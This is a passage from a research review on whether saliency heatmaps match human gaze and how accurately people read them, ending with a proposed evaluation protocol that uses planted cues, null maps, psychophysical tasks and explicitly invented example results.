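| Grad-CAM, network with attention gates | 0.343 | 0.029 | 0.678 | 0.529 |

Before the correction, the outline of the lungs matched the radiologists' gaze as well as another radiologist's gaze did, although the outline contains no information about disease. The ordinary network's map also scored higher than the map from the network with attention gates. But the ordinary network's map had a correlation of about 0.50 with the average gaze (calculated by subtraction) and only 0.44 with gaze on the X-ray in question, so it mostly matched where radiologists look on any chest X-ray.

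After the correction, the network with attention gates scored 0.029, almost the same as the human benchmark. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues conclude that its maps "excel" at highlighting the areas that radiologists look at more than usual. That seems too strong, because the human benchmark is barely above zero on a scale from −2 to 2, and radiologists still did better on shuffled AUC. Both corrected scores were positive for the 74 abnormal X-rays (0.048 for radiologists and 0.045 for the network) and negative for the 17 normal ones, which had no obvious place for everyone to look.

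The best-matching map is also an odd explanation because it gives equal weight to all 14 labels, including diseases the network predicted were absent. The researchers suggest that it matched well because radiologists have to check for every abnormality. However, a doctor who wants to know why the network predicted pneumonia needs the map for pneumonia. For the same network, a map that combined only the labels the network predicted were present had a corrected score of −0.002.

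*Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (2026) uses radiologists' gaze to train GazeX, a model for reading chest X-rays. The paper reports that when five radiologists read the same 41 X-rays, their gaze paths had average correlations of 0.55 horizontally and 0.58 vertically, which it calls moderate agreement. If a model trained this way later matches radiologists' gaze, the match shows that the training worked, but it isn't independent evidence that the model found the same signs of disease by itself.

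### Where people look and what they need to see

Studies that track gaze on plain images use it as a guide to what matters in a picture. In *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?*, Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues (2017) tested what matters to people with an online game called Clicktionary instead of an eye tracker.

In a two-player game, the "teacher" sees a photograph and moves the mouse over the parts that should help the "student" name the object. The student starts with a blank picture and sees only small squares of the photograph revealed near the teacher's cursor. Once the teacher starts, squares keep appearing until the student answers or gives up. Pairs compete to use as few squares as possible, so teachers have a reason to start with the most useful part. The researchers averaged the squares across pairs to map what people need to see. For a pair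 of glasses, the frame mattered more than the lenses.

The three experiments had 46, 14 and 12 players. The researchers compared their maps with saliency maps from a VGG16 network and with several measures of where people look.

| Compared with the Clicktionary maps | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Maps from the other half of the players | 0.79 to 0.88 |
| LRP | 0.33 |
| Class activation mapping | 0.06 and 0.10 |
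| Sensitivity analysis | 0.03 |
| Human attention data from SALICON | 0.14 |
| Fixations predicted by a visual saliency model | 0.03 |

Players agreed closely with one another but much less with the network's maps. The researchers chose the version of class activation mapping that matched the players best, but its correlation with them was still not significantly above zero.

The correlation of 0.14 is the more important result for plain-image studies. SALICON contains maps of human attention made from mouse movements during free viewing. If these are a fair substitute for gaze, most of the places people look at spontaneously are not the places they would show someone else to identify the object. However, the tasks were very different, because a teacher wants to reveal as little as possible and a free viewer has no such goal.

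*Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas* (2023) tested the effect of the task more directly. People either categorised pictures while a tracker recorded their spontaneous gaze, deliberately looked at the relevant areas, or marked those areas by hand. For pictures of single objects, the hand-marked areas were most similar to Grad-CAM maps. For indoor scenes, spontaneous gaze was the least similar, and for landscapes the similarity was low in all three tasks. A saliency method could therefore seem more or less similar to human attention depending on the task people were given.

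Qi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation strategies in humans versus current explainable artificial intelligence*, recorded where people looked while they classified images and while they explained their classifications. People explored more of the image when explaining. Some concentrated on the main object and gave more conceptual explanations, while others looked more widely and described what they saw. Saliency maps most resembled the gaze of the people who looked more widely. Maps from methods that change the image and observe the effect were closer to human gaze than maps based on the network's internal signals.

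Researchers are now applying the same design to vision-language models, which can answer questions about pictures. In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026), 49 students viewed photographs from a set of 200 that all included people. Twenty-seven said what someone in the picture was paying attention to, and 22 described the whole scene. Comparing the two groups could show whether a model's map matches human gaze in general or only during a particular task.

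### What a match with gaze is good for

In all these studies, a high score means that the model's map resembles human attention. It doesn't show that people would read the map correctly, because no participants read it, or that the map is faithful to the model. The correct map for the wolf classifier that relied on snow would highlight the snow, so it would poorly match the gaze of people looking at the wolf. An untrained network's map might match their gaze well because it outlines the animal.

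A low score is just as hard to interpret. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work by Kimeswenger and colleagues, who compared an AI with pathologists looking for tumours in images of tissue. The AI and the pathologists seemed to prioritise different areas. The AI may have detected subtle signs that the pathologists overlooked, or it may have relied on features that made no sense to them.

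Plain-image studies are more useful for predicting which heatmaps people will find plausible. People who look at the beak to identify a bird will probably find a map that highlights the beak more convincing than one that highlights the sky. A developer could record gaze once and use it to screen many saliency methods, without asking people to rate each new heatmap. The Clicktionary results suggest that these predictions would be rough, since gaze may not match what people consider important.

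Researchers can also use gaze data to make explanations. *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (2023) presents a method that learns to combine and smooth a network's internal signals so that the saliency map resembles human attention. For object detectors, which locate objects as well as naming them, the method made the maps both more plausible to people and more faithful to what the model used. For image classifiers, it made the maps more plausible but less faithful.

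### Gaze on the explanation itself

Studies in which people view heatmaps come closer to measuring perceptual correspondence because participants at least see the explanation. However, some studies that combine eye tracking with AI explanations don't show a heatmap, and others don't report where people looked.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) recorded the gaze of 19 intensive care doctors in a hospital's simulation suite. The doctors wore eye-tracking glasses and treated a mannequin for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each of six scenarios, they chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw an AI recommendation with four explanations and could change the doses. The AI was fictitious, and two of its six recommendations were dangerously high or low.

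The explanations were panels of text and graphics that showed similar past cases, the predicted effect of the dose on mortality, how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, and the five inputs that mattered most. The list of inputs was the closest to a saliency map, but none of the panels was a heatmap.

Doctors made an average of 962 fixations on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe (p = 0.002). For the explanation panels, the averages were 94 and 75, a difference too small for the study to detect reliably. Nagendran and colleagues attribute the extra attention almost entirely to the recommendation. If 94 and 75 are averages per panel, though, the four panels together account for 76 of the 258 extra fixations, or about 29%. Each scenario's explanations were the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe.

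The number of fixations on an explanation did not correlate with how useful doctors found it. The panel of past cases got 6.1 times as much gaze as its size would predict, the most of the four explanations, but doctors rated its usefulness only 1.4 out of 4, compared with an average of 3.2 for the explanations overall. The list of important inputs got 3.3 times as much gaze as expected, the least of the four. The researchers point out that text takes longer to read than a graphic, so doctors may look longer at a panel because it contains more words.

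Chanda and colleagues tracked the eyes of 76 dermatologists, 51 with a webcam and 25 with a dedicated device. Each dermatologist classified 16 images of skin lesions as melanomas or harmless moles, first with an AI's diagnosis and, at least two weeks later, with the diagnosis plus an explanation. The explanation named visible signs in the lesion and outlined them, so viewers saw no graded scores. Average accuracy, with melanomas and moles weighted equally, rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). Because every dermatologist saw the explanations second, practice may have contributed to the increase.

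The main gaze results are fixation counts for each case.

| | Dermatologist agreed with the AI | Dermatologist disagreed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 14.2 | 19.6 | 5.4 |
| Diagnosis and explanation | 16.7 | 22.7 | 6.0 |

Dermatologists made more fixations when they disagreed with the AI, but the difference was nearly as large without an explanation as with one. The explanation added about three fixations per case, and the counts don't show whether these were on the outline, the text or the lesion. The researchers interpret higher counts as a sign of greater mental effort, but acknowledge that eye tracking can't show why someone looked at something.

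*Designing for Confidence* (Karran, Demazure and colleagues, 2022) compared six ways of showing people why a network had chosen a label. The explanation was a cloud of highlighted pixels, a Grad-CAM heatmap or an outline, and it appeared either over the photograph or on a black background. In an online study, 206 people rated how confident they were that the network would identify the next picture correctly. The average rating was 5.01 out of 7 when the explanation was over the photograph and 4.55 when it was on black.

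Another 19 people viewed similar displays while an eye tracker measured their pupil size as a sign of mental effort. The researchers checked that the displays were about equally bright, since pupils also respond to light. The type of display affected pupil size and confidence, but they found no evidence that it affected confidence through mental effort.

They suggest that people who see the explanation on a black background have to keep looking back and forth between it and the photograph. Gaze positions could have tested this when both pictures were on the screen, but Karran and colleagues report none. The ratings also don't show whether people read the explanation correctly. Someone could be confident in a network because its heatmap covers the elephant, without knowing which part of the elephant scored highest.

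Two quality-control experiments in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) are closer to heatmap viewing. People checked moulds of chocolate bars for faults. They always saw whether the AI had classified the mould as faulty, and in half of each experiment they also saw highlights on the areas that led to that decision.

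The highlights made people faster. They improved accuracy when they marked the real fault and reduced it when they marked an intact area while the fault was elsewhere. The gaze data help explain the reduction, as people shown highlights spent less time searching the rest of the mould and so looked at the fault less often. The effects varied widely between people.

| People tested | Explanation they saw | Eye-tracking measure |
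|---|---|---|
| 19 intensive care doctors | Four panels of text and graphics | Fixations on each panel |
| 76 dermatologists | Text and outlined areas of skin | Fixations per case |
| 19 people in a laboratory | Heatmaps, highlighted pixels and outlines | Pupil size |
| People checking chocolate moulds | Highlighted areas of the mould | Gaze on the fault and the rest of the mould |

### Bright overlays attract gaze

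The chocolate experiments show that a highlight can change where people look, but they don't establish why. People may have looked at the highlighted area because they believed it had mattered to the AI, or because strong colour stands out from its surroundings. Viewers would probably spend some time looking at a red blob on a grey X-ray even if they thought it was a printing error.

Researchers could start to separate these effects by showing four versions of the same picture. The next table gives invented results for a photograph of a bird on a branch, where the true saliency map highlights the bird's head. The percentages are shares of total viewing time, with the rest spent on other parts of the picture.

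| What viewers see | Time on the head | Time on the branch |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 40% | 5% |
| Heatmap only, with a blob where the head would be | 60% | 3% |
| Heatmap over the photograph, blob on the head | 55% | 4% |
| Same overlay, blob moved to the branch | 30% | 25% |

People spent 40% of their time on the area the heatmap highlights when they saw the photograph alone, and 55% when they saw it with the ordinary overlay. Highlighting an area that people already wanted to look at therefore added 15 percentage points. A researcher who tested only the overlay might conclude from the 55% that the heatmap had guided people well.

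Moving the blob to the branch shows how a highlight affects gaze where viewers have little other reason to look. Here it adds 20 points to the branch and takes 10 from the head. The comparison is fair only if the moved blob keeps its size, shape and strength, and if the head and branch are about equally far from the middle of the picture. The effect on the head also has less room to grow, so a gain of 15 points there and 20 on the branch doesn't prove that the highlight works better on the branch.

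Comparing the heatmap alone with the ordinary overlay isolates the effect of the photograph underneath, because the blob is in the same place in both. The photograph gives people other things to look at and may hide weak colours. In the example, adding it reduces the time spent looking at the head from 60% to 55%. People who see only the heatmap don't know that the blob covers a bird's head, so they can't be looking there out of interest in birds.

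These comparisons still don't show whether viewers look at the blob on the branch because its colour stands out or because they think the model used the branch. The misplaced highlights in the chocolate experiments have the same ambiguity, since people had reason to believe the highlights explained the AI's decision.

Researchers could separate the two by showing everyone the same picture, but telling one group that the colour shows what mattered to the model and another that a computer placed it at random. If both groups spent 25% of their time on the branch, the colour alone would explain the increase over the photograph. If the second group spent only 10%, about 5 of the 20 extra points would come from the colour and 15 from its supposed meaning. This calculation assumes that people don't deliberately avoid a patch they believe is meaningless, though some might.

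The order of fixations could also help explain why people look at the blob. An automatic response to contrast should appear mainly in the first moments, while someone thinking about the model's decision might return to the blob later. People might also return because the blob confuses them, so a late fixation wouldn't show that they had judged its importance correctly.

### Gaze without a report of importance

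Researchers have to ask people what they take from a heatmap, and *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) comes close to doing so. In the study, 200 people from 21 countries each looked at 31 heatmaps, including one attention check. The photographs contained at least two different objects, and participants had to say which class the model was focusing on without knowing what text the researchers had given it to produce the map. Afterwards, they learned the correct class and rated how well the heatmap had helped them understand it.

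This tests whether a heatmap conveys the right object, but a wrong answer could have several causes. If the map highlights a dog when the researchers asked for the sofa, even a viewer who reads it perfectly will answer "dog". If it highlights the sofa faintly and the viewer still answers "dog", the cause may be how the map was drawn or how the viewer read it. Eye tracking could help by showing whether the viewer ever looked at the sofa.

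None of the eye-tracking studies described here, including those from 2025 and 2026, compares where people looked on a heatmap with how important they said each area was to the model. The intensive care study comes closest, but it compared fixations with ratings of usefulness.

Researchers who collect both gaze data and viewers' answers could distinguish errors that look the same in either one alone. Suppose the branch has the highest score in an overlay on the bird photograph, but a viewer reports that the head mattered most. If the viewer never looked at the branch, a more visible highlight might help. If they looked at it for a full second, they probably saw the colour but misunderstood it, or relied instead on their own idea of how to recognise a bird. A clearer legend would then be more likely to help than a brighter highlight. Another viewer might correctly name the branch after seeing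 it only in peripheral vision, and a study based on gaze alone would wrongly count them as having missed it.

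## What a standard protocol would need

As of October 2026, there seems to be no accepted standard for measuring perceptual correspondence. Recent standards and checklists deal with explanations more generally. ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025), an international technical specification on explaining AI systems, has clauses on display requirements, audience expertise and the evaluation of explanations, but no clause heading mentions whether viewers read a heatmap correctly.

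*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, by Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025), offers 14 items for judging explanations in clinical AI and says that no standardised metrics exist. According to *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics*, the checklist still needs testing in clinics before it can become a reporting standard.

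*Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025) summarises a 2025 seminar that made the closest attempt at a reusable experiment. One of the seminar's criteria is how accurately a person understands the model, its outputs and its explanations. A test of heatmap reading would fit that criterion, but the seminar did not design one. In its medical example, saliency maps are among the possible explanations, but the measures are the accuracy of doctors' decisions and of the retrained model.

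A protocol could nevertheless take most of its parts from existing work. The combination below is a new proposal that nobody has tested.

| Part | Existing practice | New proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Define what an explanation is for before testing it | Ask about importance, with a numbered legend that fixes the right answer |
| Maps | Random scores, null maps and planted cues, in separate studies | Use all of them in one study |
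| Display | Describe the settings and share the pictures | Report each result for one saliency method with one display |
| Answers | Ratings, choices and yes-or-no judgements | Collect all three from the same viewers |
| Analysis | Statistical models that allow for differences between people and images | Make the slope of the ratings the main result |
| Eye tracking | A published reporting checklist | Add it only when it could change what the designer does next |

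### Naming the quantity

*WebXAII* (2025), a paper on open-source software for running explanation studies, summarises van der Waa and colleagues' recommendation that researchers define the purpose of an explanation as a construct, meaning a named property they intend to measure, and say how it relates to other constructs. For heatmaps, the main construct should be importance, as in the 2023 definition. Researchers can ask about the model's confidence separately if they also care about it.

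The protocol still needs to specify whether viewers rate "importance" relative to the highest score in the map or in the whole set. Suppose a place has a score of 20, the highest score in its map is 40, and the highest in the set is 100. Viewers should rate the place 0.5 relative to the map, but 0.2 relative to the set. The legend has to match the choice. If the legend and the rating slider both run from 0 to 1, every rating has a correct answer, which was not true of the seven-point scale in the text experiments.

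Many heatmaps in real use have no legend. A second group could see the same pictures without one, which would show how much the legend helps. Their ratings would have no strictly correct value, but researchers could analyse them as in the text experiments.

### Maps with known values

The simplest test maps are artificial. The researcher places smooth blobs with chosen scores over photographs and gives the same place different scores for different viewers. If a bird's head scores 0.2 for one group, 0.5 for another and 0.8 for a third, people's ideas about heads can't explain a rise in ratings across the groups. The text experiments used random scores for a similar reason.

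Artificial maps may look odd enough that viewers ignore them, so the study should also include real maps from the saliency method under test. Null maps from networks with random weights show how often people see learned behaviour where there is none.

In the medical example from Stumpf and colleagues, participants see 20 images and the AI makes mistakes on about three, because more mistakes could quickly damage trust. This makes sense in a study of how people work with an AI, but in a study of how they read heatmaps, three null maps would allow only four false-alarm rates for each viewer (0%, 33%, 67% and 100%). With 20 null maps and 20 real ones, each viewer's false-alarm and hit rates could be measured in steps of five percentage points.

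### Planting a cue

Researchers can use artificial maps to test how well people read heatmaps without involving a model. To trace an error from the model to the viewer, they need a model that relies on known features, such as one trained to rely on a planted cue.

A researcher could add a small grey square to nearly all the training photographs of sparrows and to none of the finches. The square should appear in a different place each time so that viewers can't learn where to look. The researcher then has to check that the network uses it. Suppose the trained network recognises 96% of sparrows with the square but only 20% without it, and calls 90% of finches sparrows once they have a square. These invented results would show that the network relies heavily on the square. If it still recognised 90% of sparrows without the square, it would have learned other ways to identify them, and the square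 would be a poor test.

The researcher also records whether the saliency map gives the square the highest score, then asks viewers which place mattered most to the model.

| Highest score in the map | Viewer's answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Square | Square | The map found the cue and the viewer read it correctly |
| Square | Bird's head | The map found the cue but the viewer misread it |
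| Bird's head | Bird's head | The map missed the cue and the viewer read it correctly |
| Bird's head | Square | The map missed the cue and the viewer relied on something else, such as suspicion of the square |

In the last row, the viewer has the right belief about the network despite misreading the heatmap.

Researchers should not tell viewers what the planted cue is. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* asked participants whether they would recommend faulty models. Among those who knew about the cue, only the participants using TCAV, which measures how much a named concept affects the model, rejected the models. Among those who didn't know, even the TCAV group did not reject them conclusively. The TCAV result suggests that knowing the cue can change people's answers, although recommending a model involves more than reading a map.

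### Fixing the display

*Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* notes that most studies keep the display fixed and test how well explanations help people reason about predictions. Their results could depend on an untested colour scale. *See What I Mean?* (2025) shows one LRP explanation in three colour scales (blue-white-red, Coolwarm and Cividis). The scores are the same in all three, but a viewer could plausibly read the pictures differently.

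The protocol should therefore test a saliency method together with a display. Researchers would publish:

- the rule for merging colour channels and the treatment of negative scores
- the clipping points, and whether maps share a scale
- the exact colour for each value, and the legend
- the opacity of the overlay and any change to the photograph
- the method of enlarging the map, and its size on the screen

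Researchers should also publish the finished pictures and the original scores. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* recommends depositing stimuli in a stable repository where law and ethics allow, and recording changes such as cropping and colour adjustment. With both the pictures and the scores, another group can check whether different scores appear as the same colour on the screen.

An online study can't control how bright each participant's screen is. Testing a small group in a laboratory on a calibrated screen would show whether this matters. Researchers should also test colour vision, or at least ask about it, because some viewers can't distinguish the colours in a red and green scale.

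### Instructions and viewers

The instructions should say that the question is about which parts of the image affected the model's output, not which parts ought to matter. A short comprehension check could show a heatmap for a photo of a bird, with the highest score on a patch of sky, and ask which part affected the model's output most. Someone who answers "the bird" may have misunderstood the question and should see the instructions again before the study starts.

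Practice is harder to standardise. Viewers who get feedback after each practice answer may learn to correct their errors, and the study will then measure trained readers. That suits a hospital that trains its staff, but not a public website. The standard protocol could use a few practice trials without feedback.

*Salient ImageNet* (2021) screened the online workers in its studies of what a network's neurons respond to, requiring an approval rate of at least 95% and at least 1,000 completed tasks. Workers also gave reasons for their answers and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Such rules remove careless answers but may also select people who are unusually good at online tasks, so researchers need to report how many people they excluded.

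A report should include participants' expertise with the results, at a minimum their occupation and their experience with heatmaps and with the kind of image used. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found that 13 of the 128 papers that tested explanations on people didn't report how many people took part, and three gave only an approximate number. Many of the papers recruited college students. A test on students can compare two displays, but it can't show how accurately radiologists read either one.

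### Three kinds of answer

Researchers often ask whether people are satisfied with an explanation, but Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, argue that most explanations increase satisfaction, whatever their quality or correctness. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, compared three saliency methods with 166 people, using subjective measures, objective measures and mathematical metrics. They describe how best to evaluate saliency maps as an open question. Psychophysics, the study of how physical quantities relate to what people perceive, offers better-defined tasks for the narrower question of whether people read the maps correctly.

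| Task | Question | Main error it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | How important was the marked place, from 0 to 1? | Seeing differences as smaller or larger than they are |
| Choice | Which of the two marked places was more important? | Failing to tell scores apart |
| Signal or none | Does this heatmap show something the network learned? | Seeing meaning in a null map |

Rating resembles magnitude estimation, which the psychologist S. S. Stevens developed in the 1950s. He asked people to assign numbers to sensations such as brightness and loudness, and found that equal steps in the physical quantity did not produce equal steps in the numbers. A light about eight times as intense looked roughly twice as bright. Ratings of heatmaps can reveal a similar nonlinear relationship between the saliency scores and the importance people see.

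People use number scales differently. A cautious viewer may avoid the ends of the slider even when the colours are obvious. Asking viewers to choose which of two places has the higher score guards against this, because someone who never gives a rating above 0.7 can still make that choice. In 1860, Gustav Fechner described ways to measure the smallest difference people can detect, and modern experiments often use such choices to measure it.

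If viewers choose between places *A* and *B*, a simple model of their answers is:

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=\gamma_0+\gamma_1(s_A-s_B)+\gamma_2(o_A-o_B)$$

Here *s* is the score, and *o* is 1 if the place is on the main object and 0 if it isn't. The term *γ*<sub>0</sub> allows for a habit of choosing one side. If *γ*<sub>1</sub> is 8 and the other terms are zero, viewers choose correctly 75% of the time when the scores differ by 0.14.

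Some pairs should have equal scores. These pairs have no correct answer but can expose a bias. If *γ*<sub>2</sub> is 0.8, viewers will choose the place on the object 69% of the time when the scores are equal. The other place's score would have to be 0.1 higher to cancel that preference.

Choices can't replace ratings, because a viewer who always picks 0.8 over 0.3 may still think the difference is tiny. Neither task shows whether people would see meaning in a null map, because both direct viewers to particular places and imply that something there is worth judging. The signal-or-none task tests for this, using the hit and false-alarm measures described earlier. It should come first in the session, because someone who has just rated 60 marked places may start to assume that every heatmap is meaningful.

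### Scoring the ratings

Suppose viewers see places with scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and rate them 0.35, 0.5 and 0.65. The straight line through these ratings is:

$$r=0.25+0.5s$$

The slope is 0.5, so viewers report only half of any difference between scores. For example, the strongest and weakest places differ by 0.6 in the map but by only 0.3 in the ratings. A slope of 1 with an intercept of 0 would be a perfect reading. A slope above 1 would mean that viewers exaggerate differences, and a slope of 0 would mean that the scores had no effect on their ratings.

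Two common summaries, average error and correlation, would not reveal the problem. The errors are +0.15, 0 and −0.15, so they average zero. The correlation between scores and ratings is 1, but it doesn't measure the slope.

A slope of 0.5 could occur even if the colours didn't look too similar, because people tend to pull their ratings towards the middle of a scale, and a rating near either end has more room to err inwards than outwards. To estimate this effect, researchers can ask the same viewers to rate plain patches of the same colours with the same legend. If the slope is 0.8 for the patches and 0.5 for the overlays, showing the colours as a heatmap over a photograph has made the compression worse. If it is 0.5 for both, changing the overlay is unlikely to help.

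Ratings may also depend on things other than the score. A fuller model for viewer *v* and image *i* is:

$$r_{vi}=\beta_0+\beta_1x+\beta_2\,\text{size}+\beta_3\,\text{distance}+\beta_4\,\text{object}+(a_v+b_vx)+(c_i+d_ix)+\varepsilon_{vi}$$

Here *x* is the score minus 0.5, so *β*<sub>0</sub> is the expected rating of a place with a score of 0.5 when the other terms are zero. Size is the number of doublings in area from a reference size, distance is how far the place is from the centre of the picture, and object is 1 for a place on the labelled object. The last term, *ε*, is the variation the model does not explain.

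Suppose *β*<sub>1</sub> is 0.7 and *β*<sub>4</sub> is 0.08. A place on the object then gets a rating 0.08 higher than an otherwise identical place elsewhere, the same increase that raising its score by about 0.11 would produce. To separate this effect from centre bias, the study needs images with objects away from the centre and images with highlighted background near the centre.

A yes-or-no term for the object is crude, because viewers may expect a bird's beak to matter more than its wing. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) describes a study in which people named the animal features they expected to matter and chose the best explanations, so the researchers could compare the two. For a reading test, a separate group that sees no heatmaps could rate how important each place should be. Their average rating could replace the object term without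 drawing the main group's attention to its own expectations.

The terms *a<sub>v</sub>* and *b<sub>v</sub>* let each viewer have a different starting level and slope, and *c<sub>i</sub>* and *d<sub>i</sub>* do the same for images. Without the viewer terms, the analysis would treat 60 ratings from one person as if they came from 60 people. These terms also show how much viewers differ. An average slope of 0.6 could mean that everyone is close to 0.6, or that half the viewers have a slope of 0.9 and half 0.3. A new colour scale might help in the first case, but in the second it would make more sense to find out what the viewers with the lower slope misunderstood.

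Researchers should fit a curve as well as a straight line, because clipping can flatten the ratings near the top. They should run the analysis once with the original scores and once with the displayed values. If viewers read the displayed values correctly but not the original scores, the error comes from how the heatmap was drawn.

### How many people and images

Researchers can plan the sample size by simulation. They choose a slope and realistic amounts of variation, generate artificial ratings from the model, analyse them and repeat this several hundred times. If 412 of 500 simulated studies detect a difference of 0.1 between two displays, the planned study has about an 82% chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

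A rough formula shows what the simulation is likely to find. For *V* viewers, *I* images and *N* ratings in a balanced design, the standard error of the slope is approximately:

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\tau_V^2}{V}+\frac{\tau_I^2}{I}+\frac{\sigma^2}{N\,\operatorname{Var}(s)}}$$

*τ<sub>V</sub>* and *τ<sub>I</sub>* are the standard deviations of the slope between viewers and between images, and *σ* is the remaining variation in the ratings. The next table assumes *τ<sub>V</sub>* = 0.25, *τ<sub>I</sub>* = 0.15 and *σ* = 0.2, with scores spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9. Real values would have to come from a pilot study.

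| Design | Ratings | 95% margin for the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 40 viewers, 60 images, rated once | 2,400 | ±0.093 |
| 40 viewers, 60 images, rated twice | 4,800 | ±0.090 |
| 40 viewers, 120 images, rated once | 4,800 | ±0.086 |
| 80 viewers, 60 images, rated once | 4,800 | ±0.071 |

All three larger designs double the number of ratings, but recruiting more viewers helps most because, in this example, people vary more than images. A study comparing two displays usually needs fewer people if every viewer sees both, because stable differences between viewers cancel out. No viewer should see the same photograph with the same scores in both displays, because they might remember their answer.

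Repeating every trial would add little precision, but repeating some of them shows how consistent people are. If *d* is the difference between two ratings of the same place by the same person, the standard deviation of a single rating is:

$$s_w=\sqrt{\frac{\text{mean of }d^2}{2}}$$

If a viewer's repeated ratings differ from the originals by 0.30, −0.20, 0.10, −0.35 and 0.15, the within-viewer standard deviation is about 0.17. Repeating about a tenth of the trials, well apart from the originals, should be enough for an overall estimate. A viewer can be consistent but inaccurate, for example by rating every score of 0.2 as 0.35.

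Researchers should preregister the study by publishing a plan before they collect data. The plan needs to specify the main measure, the statistical model, the exclusion rules and when recruitment will stop. If researchers independently test ten factors that have no real effect, each at the usual 0.05 level, they have about a 40% chance of finding at least one significant effect by luck. They can still explore factors such as colour or shape afterwards if they label those results as exploratory.

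### When to add eye tracking

Eye tracking can separate errors people make after looking at a place from errors they make without looking at it, if researchers count only fixations that began before the answer.

The comparison needs correct answers as well as errors. If viewers have to find the most important place in 800 trials and get 200 wrong, it must also include the 600 they got right.

| | Wrong | Right | Share wrong |
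|---|---|---|---|
| Did not look at the place first | 60 | 120 | 33% |
| Looked at the place first | 140 | 480 | 23% |

Viewers had not looked at the correct place in 60 of the 200 errors (30%), but not looking probably caused fewer errors than that. They also got 120 trials right without looking directly, presumably because they noticed the colour in peripheral vision. If looking had reduced the error rate in these 180 trials from 33% to 23%, it would have prevented about 19 errors, or roughly 10% of the total. Even that figure assumes that looking caused the difference, when the maps people failed to look at might simply have been harder.

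In this example, making the bright area more noticeable would do little, and the designer should work on the legend or colours. Eye tracking is worth its cost when the answer could change such a decision. It adds little to the rating task, because the marker shows viewers where to look. It also adds little if viewers make few errors, or if the areas are too small for the tracker to distinguish. A group with limited money would usually learn more by recruiting more viewers for the three basic tasks.

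For studies that do use a tracker, Dunn, Alexander and colleagues (2023), in *Minimal reporting guideline for research involving eye tracking (2023 edition)*, provide a checklist of 14 items. Twelve apply to every study:

- the tracker's manufacturer and model, software versions and type of technology
- the sampling frequency, limits on head movement, and which eye the tracker recorded
- the measurements recorded and the lighting in the room
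- calibration, measurement uncertainty, processing steps and lost data

Studies of eye-movement timing should also report equipment delays, and studies that give gaze positions on a screen should report the viewing distance. The guideline doesn't cover pupil size or repeat general requirements such as the size of the picture, so a heatmap study has to report those separately. Dunn and colleagues advise journals against automatically rejecting a paper that is missing an item.

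Dunn and colleagues describe an earlier review by Holmqvist and colleagues as the foundation of the guideline and refer readers to it for details. Holmqvist, Örbom and colleagues (2024) retracted that review in *Retraction Note* because some of its statements relied on two references that "should not have been used". The note doesn't identify those statements, so researchers should not cite the review as evidence of how recording conditions affect data.

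The checklist remains in print. Its items came from 69 suggestions by a group of 47 people, who discussed and voted on them over three rounds, so it doesn't depend entirely on the retracted review. A 2024 correction by Dunn and colleagues only added a funding note.

### Can one protocol serve everyone?

Radiologists and model developers may want such different things from a heatmap that a shared test would suit neither group. In a study of 112 clinicians and developers described in *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, developers wanted to interpret the model and discover new patterns, while clinicians wanted explanations that made clinical sense and relied on established medical knowledge. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) summarises Liao and Varshney's argument that no single solution fits all users.

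The interviews by Boggust and colleagues support the same conclusion. A developer who evaluates saliency methods wanted to "see the metrics on that specific use case". Some users wanted heatmaps that showed only a few features, while others wanted every relevant one.

These differences are a good reason not to set a single pass mark. A false alarm might take up a few minutes of a developer's time, but it might lead a doctor to order an unnecessary scan. The differences are a weaker reason to avoid a common measure, because anyone who reads importance from a heatmap needs to know which places have higher scores. People can disagree about whether a model should use a shadow on an X-ray and still agree that the shadow's score on the heatmap is 0.8.

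A common core could therefore give everyone the same photographs, artificial maps and three tasks. Radiologists would complete an extra part with X-rays, realistic time limits and their usual viewing equipment. Developers might compare maps from several versions of a model, which makes a shared colour scale more important. Someone who only feeds scores into a statistic doesn't need either part.

The core would be useful only if its results predicted how well people read the same displays in practice. If display A beats display B in the core but radiologists read B more accurately on X-rays, a hospital that relied on the core would choose the wrong display. Researchers should test several displays on both parts before recommending the core as a standard, and until then its results should not count as evidence that a display is safe to use in a clinic.

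Another objection comes from *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026), whose subtitle urges researchers to stop running graphical perception studies and to model visualizations as images instead. A good computer model of vision could, with little effort, rule out displays in which different scores look the same. But how people read a heatmap also depends on what they think the colours mean and what they expect the network to use, and any model of that would itself need testing against people's answers.

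### A sample results entry

Saliency cards already have a place for perceptual correspondence, where Boggust and colleagues intend developers to report test results. The entry below shows what the protocol could add. **All the results are invented.** Both groups saw the same photographs of everyday objects.

| Perceptual correspondence: Grad-CAM on a ResNet-50 | 80 laypeople | 20 radiologists |
|---|---|---|
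| Slope of ratings (1 is perfect) | 0.62 (0.55 to 0.69) | 0.71 (0.58 to 0.84) |
| Average rating of a place with a score of 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Score difference that viewers judged correctly 75% of the time | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Change in rating when the place was on the object | +0.08 | +0.05 |
| Change in rating when the area doubled | +0.03 | +0.02 |
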